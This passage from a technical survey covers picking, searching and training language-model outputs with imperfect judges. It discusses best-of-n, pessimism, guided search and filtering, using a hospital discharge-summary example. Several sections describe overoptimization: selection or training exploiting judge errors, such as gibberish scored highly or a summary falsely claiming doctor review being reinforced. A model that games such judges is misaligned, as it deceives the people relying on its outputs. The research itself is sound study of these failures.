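This can never exceed 72.7%, because drawing more summaries makes the judge more likely to accept at least one but doesn't make an accepted summary more likely to be right. Meanwhile, pass@n, which is $1-0.5^n$ here, approaches 100%.

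| $n$ | This judge (accepts 80% of right, 30% of wrong) | Stricter judge (accepts 40% of right, 5% of wrong) | pass@n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 62.5% | 58.8% | 75.0% |
| 4 | 70.7% | 70.8% | 93.8% |
| 8 | 72.6% | 82.4% | 99.6% |
| 16 | 72.7% | 88.0% | over 99.9% |

The judge's acceptance multiplies the odds that a summary is right by $0.8/0.3$, or about 2.7, whatever $n$ is. On hard prompts, where the policy is right one time in ten, selection can therefore reach at most 23% accuracy. That ceiling applies to selection from a fixed policy, and repeated rounds of training on the accepted answers can change it.

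Reducing false acceptances raises the ceiling most. If the judge accepted every right summary but still 30% of the wrong ones, the ceiling would rise only to 76.9%. If it accepted 80% of the right ones and 10% of the wrong ones, the ceiling would be 88.9%. *T1* (2025), which gives small judges tools for filtering out wrong answers, proves that, for a policy that is right half the time, rejecting more wrong answers raises accuracy for every $n$ of at least two.

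The stricter judge in the table could be the same model with a higher acceptance threshold. It rejects many correct summaries, which makes the results worse when there are only two to choose from but better when there are sixteen. A judge's *ROC curve* shows how many right and wrong answers it accepts at each threshold. According to *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025), this curve and the policy's coverage determine how far a sampling method falls short of the optimum.

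Unlike in this example, a wrong answer can also do more harm than no answer. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) examined policies that repeatedly write a program until one passes a set of tests. The tests are incomplete, so some faulty programs pass. In the paper's model, the best number of attempts was three or fewer even if computing were free, because once the policy has solved the easy problems, further attempts on the hard ones mainly produce faulty programs that pass the tests. Weaker policies also had higher false-positive rates, and *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) found the same link between accuracy and false positives on three more demanding programming benchmarks. A judge's error rate measured on one policy may therefore not hold for another.

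### When more answers make things worse

When the judge returns a score, the score an answer needs to be picked rises with the number of answers, because the best of 64 has to beat 63 others. The result then depends on which answers get the highest scores. If nearly all of those are good, best-of-n can do far better than 72.7%. If the judge gives its highest scores to some rare kind of bad answer, drawing more answers makes it more likely that one of that kind appears and is picked.

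Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, calculated how much this can cost. They measure *regret*, the average true reward of a good comparison policy $\pi^*$ minus that of the method under study. It depends on the judge's mean squared error over the base policy's answers, where $r^*$ is the true reward:

$$\varepsilon^2 = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{base}}}\big[(r(x,y) - r^*(x,y))^2\big]$$

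It also depends on a coverage coefficient, which is large if the base policy rarely writes what $\pi^*$ would write:

$$C = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi^*}\left[\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

Suppose one in ten of the base policy's answers is right, and $\pi^*$ gives only those answers, in the same relative proportions. Each of them is then ten times as probable under $\pi^*$ as under the base policy, so $C$ is 10.

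For rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the bound for best-of-n is

$$\text{regret} \lesssim \frac{C}{n} + \sqrt{n\,\varepsilon^2}$$

The term $C/n$ is the loss from not having drawn a good enough answer, which shrinks as $n$ grows. The term $\sqrt{n\varepsilon^2}$ is the loss from the judge's errors, which grows with $n$. Suppose one summary in 10,000 is gibberish that deserves a 0, and the judge gives it a 1. This mistake adds only 0.0001 to the mean squared error, and a test on a few hundred summaries would almost certainly miss it. Gibberish turns up in 0.16% of requests when $n = 16$, but in 63% when $n = 10{,}000$, and the judge picks it.

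Even with the best $n$, best-of-n has a weaker guarantee than is possible. No method that only samples and scores answers can guarantee a regret below about $\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$, but the regret of best-of-n can be on the order of $(C\varepsilon^2)^{1/3}$. With $C$ near 1 and $\varepsilon$ at 0.001, these values are about 0.001 and 0.01. Best-of-n closes this gap, up to logarithmic factors, under a stricter coverage condition: the ratio $\pi^*/\pi_{\text{base}}$ must be small for every answer, not just on average. The right $n$ is then a little above the largest such ratio.

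Huang and colleagues propose an alternative, *inference-time pessimism*, which allows for the possibility that very high scores are wrong. The program draws $n$ answers, scores them and sets a cutoff. Answers below the cutoff get zero weight, and each answer above it gets a weight proportional to how far its score exceeds the cutoff. A setting $\beta$ controls how steeply the weight rises. In the last step, called rejection sampling, the program goes through the answers one by one, keeps each with a probability proportional to its weight, and returns the first one it keeps.

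Pessimism works because it limits how much selection can favor any one answer. Best-of-n can make an answer up to $n$ times as probable as it was under the base policy. With pessimism the limit is about $1/\beta$, however many answers the program draws. If $\beta$ is 0.1, the probability of the gibberish rises from one in 10,000 to at most about one in 1,000. The developer can then set $n$ by the computing budget and $\beta$ by how far they trust the judge, while in best-of-n they have only $n$ to adjust for both.

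Huang and colleagues tested both methods on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. They generated 20,000 answers to each problem and drew random subsets to simulate different values of $n$. With OASST, the smallest of their four judges, the accuracy of best-of-n first rose and then fell, while the scores of the chosen answers kept rising. The accuracy of pessimism did not fall. With Phi-3-Mini as the policy and $n = 8192$, accuracy changed as follows compared with a single answer:

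| Judge | Parameters | Best-of-n | Pessimism |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| Gemma-RM | 2 billion | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| Llama-RM | 3 billion | +12.1% | +12.0% |
| Armo-RM | 7 billion | +13.1% | +12.4% |

The comparison favors pessimism, because pessimism ran with the best $\beta$ for each case while best-of-n had to use 8192 answers, far more than anyone would choose for these judges. Even so, pessimism clearly helped only with the worst judge, and a better judge helped much more than a better way of picking. The researchers suspect the differences are small because math answers are either right or wrong. Every right answer then has the same ratio $\pi^*/\pi_{\text{base}}$, and plain best-of-n is nearly optimal in that case.

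Block later took a more favorable view of best-of-n. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) replaced average reward with the *win rate*, the share of comparisons that an answer wins on true quality, and measured the judge's error by how often it misorders two typical answers. They preferred this to squared error, which changes if all the scores are multiplied by ten, even though the judge's picks stay the same. By these measures, best-of-n with a well-chosen $n$ is as good as any method, up to a logarithmic factor.

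Returning the top-scoring of $n$ answers still does harm when $n$ is too large. A simpler remedy than rejection sampling is to return a random answer from the top-scoring fraction. With 64 answers and a fraction of one sixteenth, this means choosing at random among the four highest-scoring answers. If the fraction is fixed, drawing more answers does no harm, but the developer has to choose the fraction.

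The choice between average reward and win rate depends on how much harm a bad answer can do. A win rate counts a dangerous summary as one loss, the same as a slightly clumsy one, so rare disasters barely affect it. That seems fine for a chatbot that suggests birthday messages, but a hospital should worry more about the average and about the rare answers that the judge badly overrates.

### Picking at random, with a preference for high scores

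*Soft best-of-n* is another way to rely less on the top score. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) describes it as drawing $n$ answers and then choosing answer $i$ with probability

$$P(i) = \frac{\exp(r(x,y_i)/\lambda)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} \exp(r(x,y_j)/\lambda)}$$

With scores of 2, 4, 4 and 6, soft best-of-n picks the top answer 78% of the time at a temperature $\lambda$ of 1 and 53% of the time at $\lambda = 2$. It becomes ordinary best-of-n as $\lambda$ approaches zero and a random pick as $\lambda$ grows. For a fixed $\lambda$, the distribution of its picks approaches $\pi_{\text{base}}(y)\exp(r(y)/\lambda)$, rescaled to sum to one, as $n$ grows, and the divergence between the two shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty has the same target distribution, so soft best-of-n gives a developer an approximate preview of it without any training.

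*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) analyzes the regret of soft best-of-n when the judge makes errors. Its bounds and experiments indicate that softening the choice reduces overoptimization, mostly when the judge is poor. With an accurate judge, softening mainly discards good answers. A developer with held-out data can try a few temperatures, but it makes sense to try a smaller $n$ first, because that limits overoptimization in a similar way and saves money.

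### Choosing n

The formulas can't tell the hospital which $n$ to use, because nobody knows $C$ or $\varepsilon$ for its discharge letters. It has to measure how the quality of the judge's picks changes with $n$. It can do this by drawing, say, $N = 64$ answers to each of a few hundred held-out prompts and having the judge score them all. There is no need to draw new answers for each smaller $n$. Sort the answers from the lowest score to the highest and let $q_i$ be the true quality of the $i$-th. The average quality of the judge's pick from a random subset of $n$ is then

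$$\hat{Q}(n) = \sum_{i=n}^{N} \frac{\binom{i-1}{n-1}}{\binom{N}{n}}\, q_i$$

The fraction is the chance that answer $i$ has the highest score in the subset. If only the second-highest-scoring of four answers is right, the estimates for $n = 1, 2, 3, 4$ are 25%, 33%, 25% and 0%, so two answers would be best. One prompt isn't enough to show whether the curve is rising, flat or falling, but the average over several hundred is.

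*Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust* (2026) is about estimating such curves when generating the answers is the main constraint, as it is in mathematics, where a program can check them. For the hospital, the main constraint is the doctors' time. They can't grade 64 summaries of each of 200 letters, or 12,800 in all, but they could grade only the ones the judge picks at $n = 1$, 4, 16 and 64, which is at most 800.

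The highest point on a noisy curve usually looks better than it is. The hospital should therefore choose the smallest $n$ that does about as well as the peak and confirm it on fresh letters. If the judge's average score keeps rising after the doctors' grades have leveled off, having the judge pick from more answers no longer improves the letters. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* proposes a more thorough approach for developers with several policies, in which they measure the judge's errors and then jointly choose the policies, the number of answers, the number of judge calls and the acceptance threshold.

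### Stopping early

A fixed $n$ wastes computation on easy prompts, where the second answer may already be excellent. Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025), in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-Of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, treat each new answer as a box that costs $c$ to open and contains a random reward $v$. This is a classic problem in economics, known as Pandora's box. The best strategy is to compute a threshold $\tau$ at which the expected improvement from one more box exactly equals its cost,

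$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(v - \tau,\, 0)\big] = c$$

and to stop as soon as the best reward so far reaches $\tau$. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the expected improvement over $\tau$ is $(1-\tau)^2/2$. At a cost of 0.005 per answer, the threshold is 0.9, and it takes ten answers on average to reach it.

In practice the developer doesn't know how the rewards are distributed, and a score that is excellent for one prompt may be mediocre for another. The algorithm therefore draws a minimum number of answers and fits a curve to the scores above the median to estimate the score that only 1% of answers would exceed. It uses this score as the standard for that prompt and updates the estimate after every new answer. It deliberately errs on the high side when estimating how good further answers might be, so that it doesn't stop too soon.

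Kalayci and colleagues tested early stopping on 200 prompts with four policies of seven to nine billion parameters and two reward models. It matched the judge's score from a fixed $n$ with 15 to 35% fewer answers, and saved the most when the target score was high. But it doesn't make the score a more reliable measure of the true reward. It also requires generating answers one after another, which takes longer than generating them all at once. Drawing them in small batches would be a reasonable compromise.

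### Combining several weak judges

If three judges each accepted 80% of the right summaries and 30% of the wrong ones, and their errors were independent, a summary that all three accepted would be right 95% of the time, compared with 72.7% for a summary accepted by one judge. Real judges are often trained on similar data and make some of the same mistakes, so the gain is smaller. Asking one judge three times helps even less because it tends to repeat its own mistakes.

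The simplest way to combine judges is to average their scores, but the average can be less accurate than a single judge. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* tested this by drawing 100 answers per question from Llama 3.3 70B on four benchmarks of mathematics, science and general knowledge. The reward model with the best public ranking picked right answers 72.7% of the time. The average of the top ten reward models, which gave bad judges the same weight as good ones, did so only 69.1% of the time.

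The paper's own method, Weaver, weights 33 reward models and prompted judges by their estimated accuracy. It turns each score into a vote for or against the answer and drops the least useful judges. Ordinarily, estimating accuracy takes many labelled answers. Weaver uses the pattern of agreement between judges instead. Let $a_i$ be the share of right answers that judge $i$ accepts, $b_i$ the share of wrong ones, and $p$ the share of answers that are right. If two judges err independently, then

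$$P(i \text{ and } j \text{ both accept}) = p\,a_i a_j + (1-p)\,b_i b_j$$

The developer can compute the left side by counting, without any labels. With 33 judges there are 528 such pairs, more than enough to solve for all the $a_i$ and $b_i$. The developer estimates $p$ from labels for about 1% of the questions. Weaver then uses Bayes' rule to turn the votes on each answer into a probability that it is right, and returns the answer with the highest probability.

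| Method (Llama 3.3 70B, 100 answers) | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| First answer | 68.4% |
| Average of the top ten reward models | 69.1% |
| Most common answer | 72.2% |
| Highest-ranked reward model | 72.7% |
| Weaver | 87.7% |
| pass@100 | 91.9% |

Weaver thus achieved most of the gain possible with perfect selection and slightly outperformed a single answer from o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from early 2025, which scored 86.7%. The result calls for caution, partly because the paper also fits separate versions of Weaver to questions of different difficulty, grouped by the observed share of right answers, which a developer wouldn't know for new prompts. The independence assumption is also doubtful, and the returns diminished as the researchers added more judges.

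Running 33 judges on 100 answers takes far more computation than writing the answers, so the researchers trained a single model of 400 million parameters to predict Weaver's combined verdicts. It kept about 98% of Weaver's accuracy and cut the computation needed for judging by more than 99.9%. They trained and tested it on questions from the same benchmarks, so a developer would have to train another for a new task. A hospital could start with two or three judges from different companies and give them different weights only if the doctors' grades show that one is clearly better.

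### Comparing the answers side by side

In *generative selection*, the developer puts the question and all the candidate answers into a single prompt, and a language model analyzes them and ends with the number of the best one. This lets the model compare the answers, which a judge that scores each one alone cannot do. If seven summaries give a dose of 5 mg and one gives 50 mg, the model can detect the conflict and check the letter.

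Small models are bad at choosing among several answers without training. In *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N*, Toshniwal, Ficek and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters to do it better. They collected math problems that the model solved less than half the time. Each prompt contained between two and sixteen of the model's solutions, of which at least one and at most half were correct. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for choosing a correct solution. The table shows the accuracy of selecting from eight of the original model's answers on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark.

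| Method | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| One answer, no selection | 37.9% | 33.5% |
| Most common answer | 52.6% | – |
| Selector with 1.7 billion parameters, untrained | 38.3% | 34.7% |
| Same selector, trained on mathematics | 54.2% | 36.5% |
| Selector with 8 billion parameters, untrained | 55.4% | 41.2% |
| pass@8 | 60.0% | 45.6% |

Training made the small selector nearly as good at mathematics as one almost five times its size, but not at programming. The small selector trained only on answers from its own small base model, but it also worked on answers from stronger policies. On answers from the 8-billion-parameter model, it raised accuracy on AIME 2025 from 69.2% to 78.3%.

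Majority vote, which takes the most common answer, did almost as well as the trained selector on AIME 2025. The selector led by 1.6 points, or about half a problem out of 30. On HMMT, a harder competition, majority vote did no better than a single answer (25.0%), while the trained selector reached 36.3%. Majority vote is worth trying first whenever answers are short enough to match exactly, because it needs no judge. It doesn't work for programs or summaries, because two samples are rarely identical.

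Toshniwal and colleagues didn't include a judge that scores each answer separately, so their results can't show that comparing answers jointly is better. The hospital can find out by having both kinds of judge pick from the same sets of summaries and asking the doctors which picks they prefer. It should shuffle the order of the candidates, since position often affects a judge's choice. Eight one-page summaries fit easily into one prompt. If 64 long reports don't fit, the judge would have to compare them in small groups and then choose among the winners.

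## Letting the judge guide a search step by step

In best-of-n, the policy finishes each summary before the judge can reject it, so a summary that gets the diagnosis wrong in its first sentence takes as much computation as a good one. Guided search drops such a summary early and uses the saved computation to extend a better one.

### Scoring an unfinished answer

A judge trained on complete summaries can't reliably score partial ones. A half-written summary has no medication list yet and no advice on when to call a doctor, so the judge may give every partial summary a low score, or give the highest score to whichever looks closest to finished. The search needs a prediction of how good the finished summary will be.

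A *value model* makes that prediction. Besta, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models*, call it a critic and define it as a function from a prompt and a partial answer to the expected future reward. For the first $t$ tokens of an answer, the value is

$$V(x, y_{1:t}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{base}}}\big[r(x,y) \mid y_{1:t}\big]$$

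or the average final score if the base policy completed the answer many times from that point. To train a value model, a developer samples full answers, has the judge score them, and fits a model that predicts the final score from each beginning.

A process judge instead grades whether each step is right, and its grades can disagree with a value model's. A correct but difficult step has a low value if the policy usually fails to complete the solution from there, and a mistake has a high value if the policy usually corrects it. Values therefore depend on the policy, so a developer who switches policies should check the value model again.

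In practice the difference is often small, because few developers pay people to label steps. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (V, Rathee and Anand, 2025) describes the usual shortcut, in which a program completes the answer several times from a given step and labels the step correct if any of them reaches the right result. The label is a rough estimate of the step's value. Labelling a ten-step answer with eight completions per step takes eighty completions, and the method only works for tasks with a known right result.

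Labels for final results may be enough to train a judge that guides a search. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) compared several judges as guides for the same small policy on two sets of math problems. A value model trained only on final results was competitive, while a process judge trained on pseudo-labels for the steps did much worse. The paper's own method, which combines both kinds of supervision, beat the value model by 4.9 points in the widest search.

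A simpler option that needs no new model is for the hospital to let the policy finish each partial summary once and have the ordinary judge score the result. A single completion gives a noisy estimate of the partial summary's value, and the completions add a lot of text to generate.

### Beam search on a small example

*Adaptive Parallel Monte Carlo Tree Search for Efficient Test-time Compute Scaling* (2026) describes *beam search*, in which a program alternates between extending partial answers and discarding the worst. Suppose the program must work out how many 5 mg tablets to dispense to a patient who takes 40 mg of a drug daily for five days and then 20 mg daily for five days. At each step, it keeps two of six partial solutions.

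1. The policy writes six first lines. The value model gives 0.8 to "40 mg is 8 tablets a day", 0.7 to "the first five days take 200 mg", 0.4 to "the average dose is 30 mg a day", and less to the other three. The program keeps the top two.
2. The policy continues each of these in three ways, which makes six candidates again. The value model now gives 0.9 to "8 tablets a day, then 4 a day" and 0.85 to "200 mg, then 100 mg". It gives 0.2 to "8 tablets a day for ten days", and less to the rest. The program again keeps the top two.
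3. The policy extends these two, and the process repeats until the solutions are complete. The program returns the one with the highest final score, which should be 60 tablets.

The discarded line about the average dose was also right, since 30 mg for ten days is 300 mg, or 60 tablets. Losing it did no harm because two other good lines survived. If both survivors had been wrong, the search would have failed, because beam search never goes back to a discarded line.

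The policy wrote six continuations at every step, so the whole search generated about as much text as six full solutions. The fair comparison for beam search is therefore best-of-6, even though beam search finishes with only two families of solutions.

### Tree search and reweighting the next token

*Tree search* can keep the other branches available. For language models, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as proposing a step, checking it, branching, pruning and continuing. In *Monte Carlo tree search*, the program repeatedly walks down the tree, favoring branches with high average scores or few visits. It scores the new position it reaches and updates the average score of every step on the path, so a branch that looked poor at first can recover. The method is slower, partly because its branches grow unevenly, which makes them hard to process in the large batches that suit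 modern hardware (Yang, Luo and colleagues, *Thought-Level Beam Search for Reasoning*, 2026).

*Value-guided decoding* works on the next token. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, give the rule for a reward that is either 0 or 1:

$$\pi^*(y_t \mid x, y_{1:t-1}) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y_t \mid x, y_{1:t-1})\; V(x, y_{1:t})$$

Suppose the policy would continue with one of three words, with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and the words have values of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. Multiplying each probability by its word's value gives 0.06, 0.15 and 0.09, and dividing these by their sum gives new probabilities of 20%, 50% and 30%. If the values are exact, sampling this way at each step produces the base policy's own distribution of answers, restricted to the correct ones. For graded rewards, $V$ has to be the expected value of $\exp(r/\beta)$, and the result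 is the same target distribution that soft best-of-n converges to.

### Board games

Scoring every option is impossible for text, but a chess position has only about thirty legal moves, so a program can score them all and play the best one.

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) built such a player in *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*. They used Stockfish 16, a strong chess engine, to estimate the chance of winning after each legal move in positions from ten million human games. They then trained a network with 270 million parameters to predict these estimates. The network takes one position at a time as input and doesn't search through replies, yet it reached a blitz rating of 2895 against humans on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster level.

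Another network, trained to imitate Stockfish's chosen move, played worse. But it had much less training data, because the ten million games yield about 15 billion scored moves and only about 530 million chosen ones. When both networks trained on equal amounts of data, most of the difference disappeared. The evaluator's advantage here seems to come mainly from getting more training examples from each position.

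Playing the top-scoring move can also leave a winning position unfinished, because many moves have nearly the same high score and the network could drift between plans. The researchers had to let Stockfish choose the move in some of these positions. Scoring each step doesn't by itself produce a consistent plan, which could matter for long documents too.

DeepMind's AlphaZero (2017) goes further and trains the policy on the results of search. One network gives each move $a$ a probability $p(a)$ and each position a value $v$. Tree search uses both to explore several hundred positions per move, and the share of visits that each move receives, $\pi_{\text{search}}(a)$, is usually a better policy than $p$. The program plays against itself this way, and training then minimizes

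$$(z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_{\text{search}}(a)\log p(a)$$

where $z$ is the result of the game. The network learns to choose at once what the search found slowly, and the next search starts from a better network.

Search can still help after extensive training. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al., 2017) reports a rating of 5185 for AlphaZero's predecessor with search and 3055 for its network alone.

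In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured how much search can be replaced by more training. He trained AlphaZero-style models of many sizes to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. With ten times as much training computation, a model needed only about one-fifteenth as much search to play equally well (for example, 100 search steps per move instead of 1,500), until no search was left to remove. The boards were small, at most nine by nine, so the exact rate may not hold elsewhere.

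These games also have rules that determine who won, so training keeps correcting the value estimates against real results. The hospital lacks this advantage because a value model for summaries learns from a judge that makes mistakes.

### Guided search against plain sampling

Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) made the comparison closest to equal compute in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally Can Be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters*. They gave beam search and best-of-n the same process judge and generation budget on competition mathematics. Beam search was clearly better with small budgets, but its lead shrank as the budget grew, and it often fell behind best-of-n. On easy problems, larger budgets could make beam search worse. It kept its lead on moderately hard problems, and neither method helped much on the hardest.

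Yu, Li and Wang (2025) found a similar reversal in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*. The table shows how many percentage points of pass@n guided search gained or lost relative to independent sampling. The policy was DeepSeekMath 7B, and both methods produced the same number of finished solutions. Level 5 problems are the hardest, and the last column shows results for models trained only on the easier levels.

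| Judge and number of finished solutions | Level 1 | Level 3 | Level 5 | Level 5, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value model, 1 | +11.6 | +21.3 | +7.0 | +1.2 |
| Value model, 32 | −3.1 | −15.6 | −23.9 | −32.8 |
| Process judge, 1 | +8.5 | +12.1 | +2.5 | +5.0 |
| Process judge, 32 | −11.6 | −42.5 | −37.8 | −39.1 |

The search wrote eight candidates per step for each solution it finished, so a fairer comparison for one searched solution is eight independent samples. This makes the gains for one solution less impressive than they look, and the losses at 32 worse. However, pass@n is only an upper bound on delivered quality. A hospital sends one summary, and an imperfect judge would also miss some of the good ones among 32 independent samples, so the gap in delivered quality is probably smaller.

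For open-ended writing, the hospital's kind of task, *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* tested language models as judges on medical and scientific questions. Best-of-n beat a single answer in all 32 settings, by 7.8 points on average with four answers and 17.2 with forty. For beam search, the judge rated each partial answer's potential from 0 to 100, and the results varied much more:

| Policy and task | One answer | Beam search, 4 candidates per step | Beam search, 20 candidates per step |
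|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, medicine | 26.4 | 38.1 | 52.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, medicine | 52.2 | 53.0 | 66.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, science | 36.5 | 41.5 | 48.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, science | 55.1 | 45.7 | 54.8 |

These results are from the better of two judges. On science questions, the stronger policy would have done better with no search. The judge could see each question's rubric, which the policy could not, so both methods would probably gain less in ordinary use. The study didn't match the amount of compute the methods used, but best-of-n looks like the safer choice for this kind of writing.

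Search does better when the solutions are very long and the program waits before judging them. Yang and colleagues run 256 solutions to a problem at once. A small network scores each step from the policy's internal state, and the program regularly replaces the 16 lowest-scoring solutions with new branches from the best ones. It branches only from solutions that are at least 12,000 tokens long, because early scores are too noisy. At the end, the program chooses the answer by a vote among the solutions, weighted by their scores.

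With a four-billion-parameter policy, this method solved 65.0% of the 2024 HMMT competition problems. A majority vote among 256 solutions solved 50.8% and used two and a half times as many tokens. Using the same scorer to drop weak solutions without replacing them gave 61.7%, so most of the gain came from pruning and weighting rather than from branching. The gains on other benchmarks were mostly smaller. The study had no baseline in which the scorer picked the best of the 256 solutions, so it doesn't show that search beats best-of-n.

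### How one early error ruins a search

The judge chooses once in best-of-n, but in beam search it has to choose well at every step. If a solution takes twenty steps and the judge has an independent 95% chance of keeping at least one good branch at each step, all twenty choices succeed only 36% of the time.

Yu, Li and Wang checked whether the value model had discarded good partial solutions in the searches that failed. They completed each partial solution several times to see whether it could still lead to the right answer. In 77 to 89% of the failures, depending on the policy and the problems, there was a step where the candidates included good partial solutions and the value model discarded all the good ones. As they raised the number of candidate first steps to 256, more problems had a good first step among the candidates, but the judges' choices improved only slightly, stopped improving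 or got worse.

Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, explain why wider searches meet more errors. Suppose one of $n$ candidates is right, its true quality is $\Delta$ higher than the others', and the judge's scores have random errors with standard deviation $\sigma$. The best score among the wrong candidates is then inflated by about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(n-1)}$, simply because it is the largest of many. It overtakes the right candidate's expected score when $n$ exceeds

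$$\hat{n} = 1 + \exp\left(\frac{\Delta^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

This gives about 3 candidates if $\Delta = \sigma$, 8 if $\Delta = 2\sigma$, and 91 if $\Delta = 3\sigma$. A modest improvement in the judge therefore allows a much wider search.

The formula doesn't establish the paper's conclusion that search becomes harmful beyond $\hat{n}$. It assumes that only one candidate is right however many the policy writes, but a larger pool usually contains more right ones. As long as right candidates tend to score higher than wrong ones and are subject to the same random errors, the top scorer is still right more often than a candidate picked at random. The formula is better read as a warning about steps where good candidates are rare.

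The gains from step-by-step search depend heavily on the judge. Dalal and colleagues ran beam search with three policies of seven to eight billion parameters on 5,975 questions from ten subjects. Compared with no selection, keeping four partial solutions chosen by a process judge raised accuracy from 42.3% to 51.2% for Mistral, from 59.2% to 65.4% for Llama, and from 71.7% to 75.1% for Qwen. When each policy's confidence in its own text was used as the score instead, Qwen didn't improve, Llama fell by 5.4 points and Mistral fell by 3.9. The text a policy is confident in is often fluent, but it can still be wrong. These searches drew sixteen candidates per step, but the study compared them with a single answer rather than with best-of-16.

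A developer can look for problems without labels by checking the gap between the top two scores. In one subject where confidence-guided search did badly, the gap was below 0.1 in 44% of 2,770 selections, so the choice was often close to random. A short trial that compares using two partial solutions with using one is more informative.

Small errors can also add up, even when no single choice is badly wrong. Rohatgi and colleagues give the example of a policy that writes random strings of the letters a, b and c, where any string without a c is correct. Suppose the value model overrates every string that ends in a by 10%. Value-guided decoding then writes the letter a 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. Nobody would notice this in a string of 100 letters, but a string of 10,000 would have about 240 too many a's, almost five standard deviations above the expected number. All these strings are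 still correct, so the error only reduces their variety. If the value model instead slightly overrated vague sentences, long summaries would become noticeably vaguer.

### Letting the search change its mind

One remedy is to choose partial answers at random while favoring those with high scores, as soft best-of-n does for finished answers. When Yu, Li and Wang tried this, the share of selections that kept a good partial solution rose by up to about 12 percentage points. Finishing each candidate once and scoring the result also raised the share, by 1.7 to 6 points, even though the scores came from the same value model. They measured only single selections, so the effect on final answers has not yet been shown.

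Rohatgi and colleagues' method, VGB, lets the program delete what it has written. It treats writing as a random walk on the tree of partial answers. At each move, the program either adds a token, with the weights from value-guided decoding, or removes the last one, with a weight equal to the current value. If the values are accurate, both directions are equally likely, because a partial answer's value is the average of its continuations' values. A value that is too high makes the program more likely to step back at the next move. For example, if the current value is 0.6 but the continuations average only 0.2, the program steps back with a probability of $0.6/(0.6+0.2)$, or 75%.

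If every value is within a constant factor of its true value and the final scores are exact, the finished answers follow the intended distribution as closely as the developer likes, however long the answers are. But the number of moves grows at least with the square of the length, so an answer of 100 steps could take roughly 10,000 moves. In the experiments, the program stopped at the first complete answer, which takes fewer moves but gives up part of the guarantee.

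The tests were small. On strings of matching brackets, with equal numbers of calls to the policy, no setting of either of two simpler methods beat VGB on both accuracy and variety. When a model with half a billion parameters wrote test cases for Python functions, VGB matched the intended distribution of lengths better than value-guided decoding without backtracking, but it was no better at matching the distribution of data types. Whether VGB would be worth using for page-long text is an open question.

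### Feeding good answers back to the policy

A developer whose judge only evaluates finished answers can still use earlier attempts to improve later ones. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, a judge wrote feedback on one answer and the policy revised that answer once. This raised the average score in all eight settings, by 1.1 to 22.8 points.

*Sequential reward filtering*, which Yu, Di and colleagues (2025) propose in *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute*, uses only scores:

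1. The policy answers the prompt and the judge scores the answer.
2. If the score reaches a threshold, the program adds the answer to the prompt.
3. The policy answers again with up to three of the latest accepted answers in view.
4. After $n$ answers, the program returns the one with the highest score.

The theory treats a language model as a mixture of writers with different habits. Suppose 10% of the mixture is a careful writer who is right 40% of the time, and the rest is a careless one who is right 2% of the time. A fresh answer is then right 5.8% of the time. If the judge accepts only right answers, the probability that an accepted answer came from the careful writer is $0.04/0.058$, or 69%. A model that continues in the same manner will be right about 28% of the time on its next attempt. With best-of-n, each draw would still be right 5.8% of the time. The advantage is largest on hard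 prompts, because on easy ones plain sampling finds a good answer before the filter can help.

Yu, Di and colleagues tested two small Qwen3 models on five benchmarks of mathematics and science. Filtering consistently beat best-of-n and a version that put every recent answer into the prompt, good or bad. On three of the benchmarks, the other methods gradually caught up as $n$ grew. Filtering also stayed ahead when the researchers stopped every method as soon as best-of-n finished. In the main tests, the prompt also asked the model to criticize its earlier solutions, which could have explained the gain. But filtering kept its lead on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, when all the methods used nearly the same prompt.

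The threshold needs some tuning. On MATH-500, settings from 0.93 to 0.97 worked about equally well, while 0.90 let in too many bad answers and 0.99 rejected too many good ones. With a judge trained only on finished answers, accuracy fell slightly at large $n$, and the researchers suspect overoptimization. Filtering can make overoptimization worse than it is in best-of-n. If the hospital's judge accepts a summary that falsely claims a doctor has checked it, that summary becomes an example for the policy, which is then more likely to repeat the claim.

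## Training a policy on the judge's scores

Unlike selection and search, training changes the policy. The most common training algorithm, GRPO, is simple enough to work through by hand.

### One update, step by step

The program takes a discharge letter from the training set and has the policy write eight summaries, and the judge grades each one from 0 to 10. Suppose the mean of the eight scores is 5.5 and their standard deviation is 1.5. Each summary $y_i$ with score $r_i$ then gets an *advantage*:

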